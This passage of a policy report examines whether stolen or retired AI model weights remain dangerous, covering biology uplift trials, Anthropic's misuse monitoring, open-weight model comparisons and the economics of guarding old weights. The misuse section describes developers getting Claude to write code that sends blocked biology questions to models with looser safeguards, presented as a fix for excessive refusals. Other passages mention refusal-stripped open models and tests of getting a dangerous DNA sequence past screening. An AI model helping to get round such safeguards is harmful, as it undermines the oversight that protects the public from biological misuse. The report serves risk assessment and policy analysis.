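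A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Anthropic co-sponsored it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

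The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference, so the trial found no benefit on this measure.

But the trial was a weak test of that measure. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

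After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even some hindrance, but an effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, or about two more novices in every hundred finishing it, if the internet group's 6.6% is the right baseline.

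Some of the smaller results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with your hands. On one task the models often made mistakes that a novice couldn't spot. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task, and the AI group trusted the models less as the weeks went by.

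The trial tested old models, which is a fault when judging today's models but hardly matters here, because a stolen Opus 4 would still be a mid-2025 model. A more important limitation is that participants could choose between several companies' models, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of Opus 4. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI and no specialised tools, although some simplified tasks made the work easier than a real project.

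### A large benefit on a screen, a small one at the bench

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, they also outscored the experts, who had used only the internet.

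| Trial | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot (8 people) | Basic laboratory procedures | No sign of a benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 (groups of 8 to 10) | Writing a plan | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 trial (153 people) | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | About 1.4 times the success rate per task (0.74 to 2.62) |
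| Zhang, 2026 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |

These ratios measure different things, so their exact sizes aren't comparable, and a test score can rise a lot without making a failed project succeed. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models supply knowledge much better than skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reaches the same view. It also cites a study in which newer models accurately guided a user through a laboratory procedure with a real human virus. That study is a warning about 2026 models but provides little evidence about Opus 4.

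Zhang also reports that models working alone often did better than novices working with models, so the novices were failing to use much of what the models could do. A thief who learned to ask better questions, or who let the model work through problems alone, would get more from the same weights, as LLaMA's users did. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that reduce some of the errors their participants ran into, and people could connect such tools to an old model.

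None of these trials included people who have good laboratory skills but lack the specific knowledge a project needs. The review suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts much with new kinds of weapon, but someone who is an expert in one field and a beginner in another falls between the two groups it studied. If such people gain more than novices do, the laboratory trial understates the danger of a stolen copy.

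Even if the model's weights would help an attacker only modestly, they may still be worth guarding, because a successful biological attack could spread far beyond its first victims. Anthropic considers biological risk low in probability and high in impact, and admits that its staff disagree about how large it is.

### Who could steal Opus 4, and who would gain

Opus 4 might help novices, but they are unlikely to be able to steal well-guarded weights. State hackers are the most capable thieves, but their governments can employ trained biologists, who would learn little from Opus 4. By this reasoning, leaving leading states out of the attackers that ASL-3 security covers made more sense for biology than it would have for hacking, where a model like Mythos Preview can do the work of many experts.

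This assumes that the file stays with the thief. If a state sold, lost or published Opus 4, novices could get it without breaking into Anthropic. Whether the thief shares the model affects the danger more for Opus 4 than for Mythos Preview, because a single skilled group could do great damage with a hacking model.

Terrorists and the other groups that ASL-3 was designed to stop might also steal the weights themselves if Anthropic relaxed its security after retiring the model. Whether this matters depends on how well open-weight models already perform the same biological tasks.

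A rival could also reproduce the ability without stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers, a process called distillation, can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the new one. Anthropic gives no figures for biology, and it has a commercial interest in the argument because it is trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling Claude.

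### Defences against a biological attack

Better defences against biological attacks would reduce the danger from a stolen Opus 4 and from any other model. The available measures work at different stages of an attack, and most take much longer to put in place than a software patch.

Companies that make custom DNA for researchers can stop a misuser before an attack, whatever AI model that person consulted, by screening orders and customers before shipping. Anthropic tested whether its models could design an order that would pass such checks and still be usable. Each model could manage one or the other, but none, including Opus 4, managed both. That is encouraging, but the test didn't cover newer models or suppliers that don't screen.

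Screening is probably the fastest of these defences to expand, since it needs mostly software, staff and rules, but progress has been slow. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, yet at the end of 2025 neither the United States nor the European Union legally required every supplier to screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to replace the existing federal framework, and the office missed the deadline. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research money buy only from suppliers that screen, a proposal Anthropic welcomed. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

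Disease surveillance can shorten the time before anyone responds to an attack, though it can't stop one. Doctors, laboratories and wastewater testing can reveal an unusual outbreak within days or weeks if the system is already running. Countries need years to build such a system, and they have to keep paying for it when there are no outbreaks. International cooperation has recently strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. Amended International Health Regulations, which created a new highest alert level called a "pandemic emergency", took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected them, and its withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026.

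Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost eleven months later. That was a record, and making and distributing enough doses for the world took far longer. Governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, have since set a target of 100 days. Meeting it depends on research done before an outbreak, and some of that has stopped. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid-19.

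A vaccine programme that began on the day Opus 4 came out and matched the record speed would have finished about two months before the model was retired. But nobody could have started one, because a vaccine usually protects against a particular disease and nobody knows which disease an attacker would choose. Software companies don't face this problem in the same way. Mozilla had both Firefox and Mythos Preview, so it could look for the flaws the model would find.

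Stockpiles of masks, other protective equipment and general-purpose medicines avoid this difficulty because they are useful against many diseases. A government can buy them in a year or two if factories have the capacity, but it has to replace them as they expire. Better ventilation and air filtering in buildings would also help against many airborne diseases, though refitting a country's buildings would take decades.

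In the expression for added danger, these measures raise R(t), the share of harm that defences prevent, but slowly and with setbacks. Software patches normally stay in place, but a surveillance network can lose its funding, a stockpile can expire and people can stop getting vaccinated. A model with real biological ability would have to be contained for years to give such defences time to catch up, many times longer than the five months that Mythos Preview's defenders had. Opus 4's ability may be too modest to require that much time, but the weights would still have it when those years were over.

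### What monitoring catches and a thief would escape

Anthropic's misuse report shows what a developer can do about suspicious biological work while it still runs the model. The report, released on 10 September 2026, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Five of the cases concern biology. The users in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

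In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have made a virus more dangerous, though it could also support new vaccines. The block led Anthropic to a platform that sold hidden access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the network, and informed governments and other AI companies.

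The operator returned within days. Its developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to rival models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals. So monitoring did not end the research, but it alerted Anthropic and several governments to it and kept the most sensitive questions away from Claude.

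Another researcher planned work on a dangerous animal virus over several weeks and thousands of messages. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher could use only two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic deprecated it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with analysis, planning and writing. Withdrawing a model can therefore change which models a misuser can use, but only if the developer controls every copy.

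In the other three cases, the classifiers let nearly all of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from copying known weapons. One case involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. In the other two, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could have become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect an expert's intentions, and that only vetted users should have access to its models' strongest biological abilities.

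Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had military uses. Nobody outside the company has checked these findings, and users who hid their purpose wouldn't appear in them.

If these users had held a stolen copy of Opus 4, no classifier would have blocked the grant application and prompted an investigation, and Anthropic would have had nothing to tell governments. A user who removed the model's refusals could also have asked directly for help, whereas people using a served model have to disguise such requests as ordinary research.

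A stolen copy of Opus 4 might still have been a poor choice for these scientists, who went to some trouble to get help from the best model available. Anthropic says Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. Someone with a well-equipped laboratory and hidden access to Opus 5 would have had little use for Opus 4. It would have been more useful to a person who knew much less, needed help for months and could not risk leaving a record, which is close to the kind of user ASL-3 was meant to stop.

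## gpt-oss: measuring danger against models anyone can download

The novices Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop don't need to steal Opus 4 if they can download a free model that helps them as much. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a stolen model stays dangerous.

OpenAI faced a similar comparison in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. This section discusses the larger of the two, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI knew it could never withdraw the weights, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous malicious users could make the model, and how much that would add to what other free models already offered.

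### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers usually test the version of a model that they release, and often report little more than how frequently it refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) considered this inadequate for an open model, because a determined attacker would modify it first. They therefore acted as an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as good as possible at biology or hacking. They did not publish these versions.

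OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the tests. The first was whether an adversary could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In this report's terms, the first question is about absolute hazard and the second about marginal hazard.

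For comparison, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave the models four biology tests of their own. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more.

| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against open models |
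|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

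In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used hacking puzzles and five small simulated networks. No model, including o3, took over any network without hints. gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles too, and the extra training barely helped. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching code in private might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

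OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the released version. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological ability, and OpenAI went ahead. Casper and colleagues later counted more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b.

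The comparison has errors in both directions. The researchers gave gpt-oss special training but tested the other open models as released, so gpt-oss probably added less danger than the scores suggest. But a real attacker might find better data or tools than the researchers did. They describe their training data as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

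The results also give a rough idea of how long a stolen copy of o3 would have been more capable than free models. On SecureBio's tests, a free model could match o3 within four months of its April 2025 release, but only after expensive extra training. o3 was still ahead on most of OpenAI's own tests, so the date on which a free model catches up can depend on which test the researcher picks.

### The marginal-risk framework

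Most arguments about open models now rely on a framework from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. Their example is a language model that gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. That sounds alarming, but much of the same information is on the internet. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps:

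1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete. They claimed that the other six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, not that those studies were wrong.

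Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They found that open models added considerable risk for fake sexual images, because people without technical skill could use adapted models to target a particular person. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. That was reasonable in early 2024, but GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox. They had stated their assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs to be dated and checked again later.

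The framework fits a stolen checkpoint quite well. In the first step, the threat might be a small group that wants help with a virus, or a criminal who wants to break into companies. In the second, the existing risk has to include what the attacker could do with the best free models of the day if he worked as hard on improving them as he would on the stolen one. It might also include closed models that he could trick into helping, although he would risk being noticed.

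Stolen weights add no further danger once a downloadable model matches them in the dangerous skill. General benchmark scores are a poor guide to when that happens. Kimi K3, for example, was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking.

A model may have several dangerous skills. If *t*₁ is the date on which a free model matches the first of them, *t*₂ the date for the second and so on, then the file stops adding danger at

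T = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

A stolen model adds danger until free models match the last of its dangerous skills, so the latest date counts, not the average. But an attacker isn't limited to a single free model, as one-to-one comparisons assume. He can download several and use each for what it does best. A free model for biology and another for programming may together replace a stolen model that neither could replace alone, unless the task needs both skills at once.

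Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, so it cannot settle whether to publish a model. This limit matters less for theft, which brings the public few benefits. They also acknowledge that the framework covers only known risks, which is a bigger problem when weights are stolen. Nobody can look for a free equivalent of a skill that nobody has noticed, so a finding of "zero marginal hazard" applies only to skills that someone has tested.

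### How well free models do in biology

Reflection AI, an American company, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the broadest recent comparison, with biology results for Beam and 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The report's four knowledge tests are recent versions of the ones SecureBio used for gpt-oss.

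| Knowledge test | Expert comparison score | Best open-weight model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% | 61% |

All 13 models beat the expert comparison score on the molecular biology and pathogen tests. The lowest score on the pathogen test, which covers viruses that specialists consider possible weapons, was 48.3%. Rankings vary widely between tests. Beam came first on pathogens but eighth on molecular biology. On a separate test of weapons-relevant chemistry, it scored 62.4%, against 78.2% for GLM-5.3.

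The models also did well on some tasks that need several steps. In one, a model had to plan how to build a long DNA sequence from short pieces. Eleven of the 13 models solved each of the ten examples at least once in three attempts. In another, a model had to get a dangerous sequence past screening software in a usable form. Kimi K3 scored highest, averaging 46.2%, and produced the only attempt that all three AI graders judged perfect. Opus 4 had failed a similar test that Anthropic ran in 2025. The two tests differ, and Reflection AI ordered no DNA, but a free model may now be better at this than Opus 4 was.

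Refusals offer little protection. SecureBio also wrote 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them, Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while the other ten models each refused 35.9% or less. These rates apply only to unmodified models. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 results for such models.

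Reflection AI tested no closed models, so its results don't show directly whether a free model has caught up with Opus 4. Indirect evidence suggests one has, at least on written questions. o3 was ahead of Opus 4 in general ability, a specially trained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger open models. If written tests measured the whole danger, a copy of Opus 4 stolen today would probably add very little danger.

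### Matching on tests and matching in use

Written tests leave out much of what a misuser needs. Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people, and its results look very different from the test scores. Twenty people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to plan, entirely on paper, a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert graded the plans on 14 points.

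Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, apparently out of 100. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial does not support so strong a conclusion. No participants worked with only the internet, so the trial cannot show what either model adds. Because 17 of the 20 people scored zero, it is also weak evidence of which model is more useful. An attack needs only one capable person, so the single score of 56 may matter more than the zeros. Reflection AI calls the trial one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

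Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4 allowed more time and used a different marking scheme than the Kimi K3 trial, so the two trials don't show whether Kimi K3 helps people as much as Opus 4. A researcher could find out by giving both models to similar groups with the same task and graders. No published trial seems to have compared an old closed model with a new open one this way.

Wallace and colleagues mention other differences between models that test scores may not reflect, such as how easy a model is to run or train further and how often it makes things up. Made-up answers are a particular problem for novices, who often failed to spot the models' mistakes in the laboratory trial. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ in how much they help a novice. An expert would notice the errors and might find both models equally useful, so a free model could match a stolen one for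 experts before it did for novices.

This uncertainty can make the date when a stolen file stops mattering earlier or later. A free model that scores lower may still be more useful in practice if thousands of people have written tools for it, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### How small steps add up

The marginal-risk argument has a flaw that appears only when many developers use it. Suppose the best free model scores 4 for help with some biological task, and every developer publishes a model if it scores at most one point more than the best free model. After six releases that each add one point, the best free model scores 10. Every developer followed the rule and could honestly claim that its own release changed little. Over the same period, the marginal hazard of a stolen model that scores 10 fell from 6 to zero, because free models now give the same help.

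Bengio and colleagues make the same point more generally, warning that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable. Wallace and colleagues raise it about their own method, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases does not gradually push free models to a High or critical level "without any clear step change improvements".

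Developers already judge the danger of new models by comparing them with earlier open ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's researchers then compared a programming model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. The programming model performed at or below their level on biology and chemistry, and the researchers concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. Reflection AI compared Beam with a dozen models, including gpt-oss-120b and several much stronger ones. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, a rating it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models.

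None of these decisions looks unreasonable by itself. Meta's model would have given an attacker nothing he couldn't already download. But OpenAI also had a fixed limit, the High level, which does not move when a competitor publishes a stronger model. A purely relative rule has no such limit, so the most permissive developer sets the standard for everyone else.

Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI, would show the total increase in danger. But it would not always change a developer's decision whether to release a model, because holding one back does not make the others less available, even if free models as a group have become too dangerous.

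### If free models stop improving

The objection that free models will catch up holds only if developers keep publishing better ones. Developers could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or remove dangerous material from the training data, and governments could restrict releases.

Existing free models would remain available in any of these cases, so F(t), the level that free models offer, would stop rising but would not fall. If free models have already matched Opus 4's biological abilities, a halt in new releases would not make a stolen Opus 4 file valuable again. But a stolen copy of a stronger model, such as Opus 5, could keep its lead indefinitely. To use invented numbers, if the file scores 10 and free models stop at 7, the gap stays at 3 until defences improve, however old the file gets.

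Removing knowledge from training data is the most practical way to make future open models safer in biology, but the evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained without harmful material resisted later tampering ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removal works best when it covers a whole field of science and poorly when it covers only niche topics. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

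OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data mildly, removing hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of some biology data. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving. Wallace and colleagues saw no easy gain in safety from this, and thought it might also mean an attacker would gain little by putting the missing material back.

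If stronger filtering works, future free models could become excellent at programming and general science while remaining poor at the dangerous parts of biology. General scores would then be even more misleading about the danger of stolen weights than they are now. A closed model from 2026 might score far below a free model from 2029 on general tests and still be more useful to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. Old weights would therefore need to be guarded for longer.

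### The dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) links the dispute that followed to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to American models at a much lower price. The measures considered included sanctions on Chinese companies that the administration accused of distilling American models.

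On 24 July, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia published an open letter against restrictions. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Many signatories had a commercial stake in the outcome, including Reflection AI, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, which publish, host or run open models.

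Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This is a fair point about theft, because the public may face the dangers of a secretly stolen closed model without knowing of the theft, whereas researchers can at least study a model that everyone has.

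Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, is less hostile to open models than some of his critics suggested. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because the people who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights.

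He did think that open models could carry more risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers can't easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so these proposals could help its business, though the tests would apply to its models too.

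He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, sufficiently capable models might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. He wanted tests to settle such questions rather than assumptions on either side.

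The argument continued in August, when the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a post on X (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

The two sides were partly talking about different dangers, so both could be right about their own examples. The letter's case for defenders rests on cybersecurity, while Amodei's example comes from biology, where a hospital gains little protection by downloading the same model as an attacker.

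Their policies would also have opposite effects on the incentive to steal old weights. If governments leave open models alone, free models will probably match most stolen ones within months, and there will be no reason to steal an old model. If governments use safety tests to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of free models, fewer people will have those abilities, but the closed models that have them will stay worth stealing long after customers have moved on. Amodei's proposal therefore depends more on companies keeping their old weights secure.

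## What a developer gains by guarding an old model

A developer may need to guard an old model long after the model has stopped earning money. Whether the developer would keep paying for security depends on how much a theft would still cost the company, how much it would harm everyone else, and how much the security costs. Developers don't publish these figures, so the example below uses invented ones.

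### An illustrative example

Suppose that the theft of a new model would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business, and that the loss halves every four months as the model ages. The theft would also cause $1 billion of expected harm to others, however old the model is. This is an average over all possible outcomes, so it could mean one chance in a thousand of a $1 trillion disaster. For $15 million a year, the developer can buy a security measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%.

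When the model is *a* months old, the measure is worth this much to the developer each year:

(5% − 1%) × $2 billion × 2^(−a/4)

Other people gain 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million a year, at any age.

| Age of model | Developer's loss from a theft | Developer's yearly gain | Others' yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $2 billion | $80 million | $40 million |
| 4 months | $1 billion | $40 million | $40 million |
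| 8 months | $500 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 12 months | $250 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| 24 months | $31 million | $1.25 million | $40 million |

The developer's gain falls below the $15 million cost after about 10 months. A company that counted only its own losses would then drop the measure, although it would still be worth far more to society than it cost. If the harm to others never faded, dropping the measure would have cost the developer and the public about $110 million in total by the end of the fifth year.

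Suppose that a free model of equal ability appears at month 12 and the harm to others ends then. The gap between the developer's interest and the public's lasts only about two months, and the combined loss is about $7 million. This estimate is probably too high, because a thief who took the file in month 11 could use his lead for only a month. If the harm from a theft instead shrinks steadily to zero over the first year, the gap lasts about six weeks.

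The length of the gap also depends on how quickly the developer's own loss fades. A four-month halving time matches the faster estimates of how quickly the price of a given ability falls, but Anthropic has kept models on sale for a year or more, so the loss may fade more slowly. With an eight-month halving time, the measure would pay for itself until month 19, well after the free model appeared, so there would be no gap.

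In hacking, a free model seems to have matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits in under five months. On the example's figures, it would have been in the developer's own interest to guard the file throughout that time. The example gives more reason to worry about a biological ability that free models don't match for many years, because the developer would lose its own reason to pay for security long before the danger ended.

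### Why a careful company would cut its spending

The standard model of this decision is older than the AI industry. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The letter v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds once the company has spent z. The company gains most when it picks the z that maximises

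[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each further dollar helps less than the one before. For two broad families of S, they found that the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss and is usually much less.

In the example, the $15 million measure costs 15% of the developer's expected yearly loss at launch, which is $100 million (5% of $2 billion). Just before the developer drops the measure, it costs 80% of the expected loss and is still worth buying. This doesn't contradict the 37% result, which applies to security that a company can buy in small amounts. In the example, the developer must buy the whole measure or none of it. A manager who used 37% as a rule of thumb would cancel the measure at about month five.

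Letting the developer choose any amount is more realistic. One of the simplest forms that fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions is S = v/(αz + 1), where α is a constant that measures how well the money works. If α is set so that $15 million a year again lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, the best spending at each age is:

| Age of model | Best for the developer | Best for everyone, if harm to others stays constant |
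|---|---|---|
| Launch | $15.6 million | $20.0 million |
| 12 months | $3.1 million | $11.6 million |
| 24 months | Nothing | $10.2 million |

The developer now cuts its spending from the first month and ends it at about month 19. The yearly chance of theft rises from 1% at launch to 2.7% after a year, then returns to 5% when the spending ends. Each year's budget would look reasonable next to what the old model was still worth, and the company's records would show no single decision to abandon it.

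Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, later showed that counting harm to outsiders raises the best level of security spending by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. In the example, that loss is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million a year, so the harm to others could justify up to $18.5 million of extra spending annually. Even a large public interest can therefore justify only a limited security budget.

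Gordon and Loeb's original model fits old AI weights awkwardly in two ways. It treats the loss as fixed and all decisions as simultaneous, though they acknowledged that the loss would really change over time. It also excludes national assets and catastrophic losses, because a company facing ruin does not judge risks by their average loss. A theft that helped someone start an epidemic would cause a catastrophic loss, though mostly to people outside the company.

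### When the guard is not the one who suffers

Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. American banks, for example, generally had to refund customers for card fraud unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

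So the worked example could be too favorable to the developer. It assumes the developer buys less security as the model ages but makes good use of what it buys, whereas the British banks had the money and wasted it. A company that no longer cares about an old model might keep paying for the storage system while nobody checks the access list or reads the alerts.

Anderson and Moore also describe the opposite case, in which people know how to protect others but don't. A computer owner in 2000 might have paid $20 for software to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop his machine from attacking Microsoft's website. They compare insecure machines to air pollution because others bear some of the harm. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House Council of Economic Advisers applied the same reasoning to whole industries, concluding that a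 company can act rationally and still spend too little on security when attacks harm outsiders.

A model fits this pattern more closely as it ages. In the example, a theft at launch would cost $3 billion, and the developer would bear two-thirds of that. Its share falls to a fifth at month 12 and about 3% at month 24.

### Reasons to keep paying

The example leaves out several reasons for a developer to guard an old file, and some of them are strong enough to change the result.

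Most of the security that protects an old model also protects the new ones. A company that already has locked-down servers, security staff and a system for approving access pays very little to protect one more file. If guarding the old model costs only $1 million a year extra, the measure in the example pays for itself until about month 25. Moving the old file somewhere less safe would also take some effort.

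Keeping old weights in the same secure store as new ones works for a company that stays at the frontier, but it fails for one that goes bankrupt, stops building large models or sells itself to a buyer who wants its staff but not its archive. The old weights alone must then justify the expense of the whole security system. A shared store also lets a thief who breaks in once steal every generation of model.

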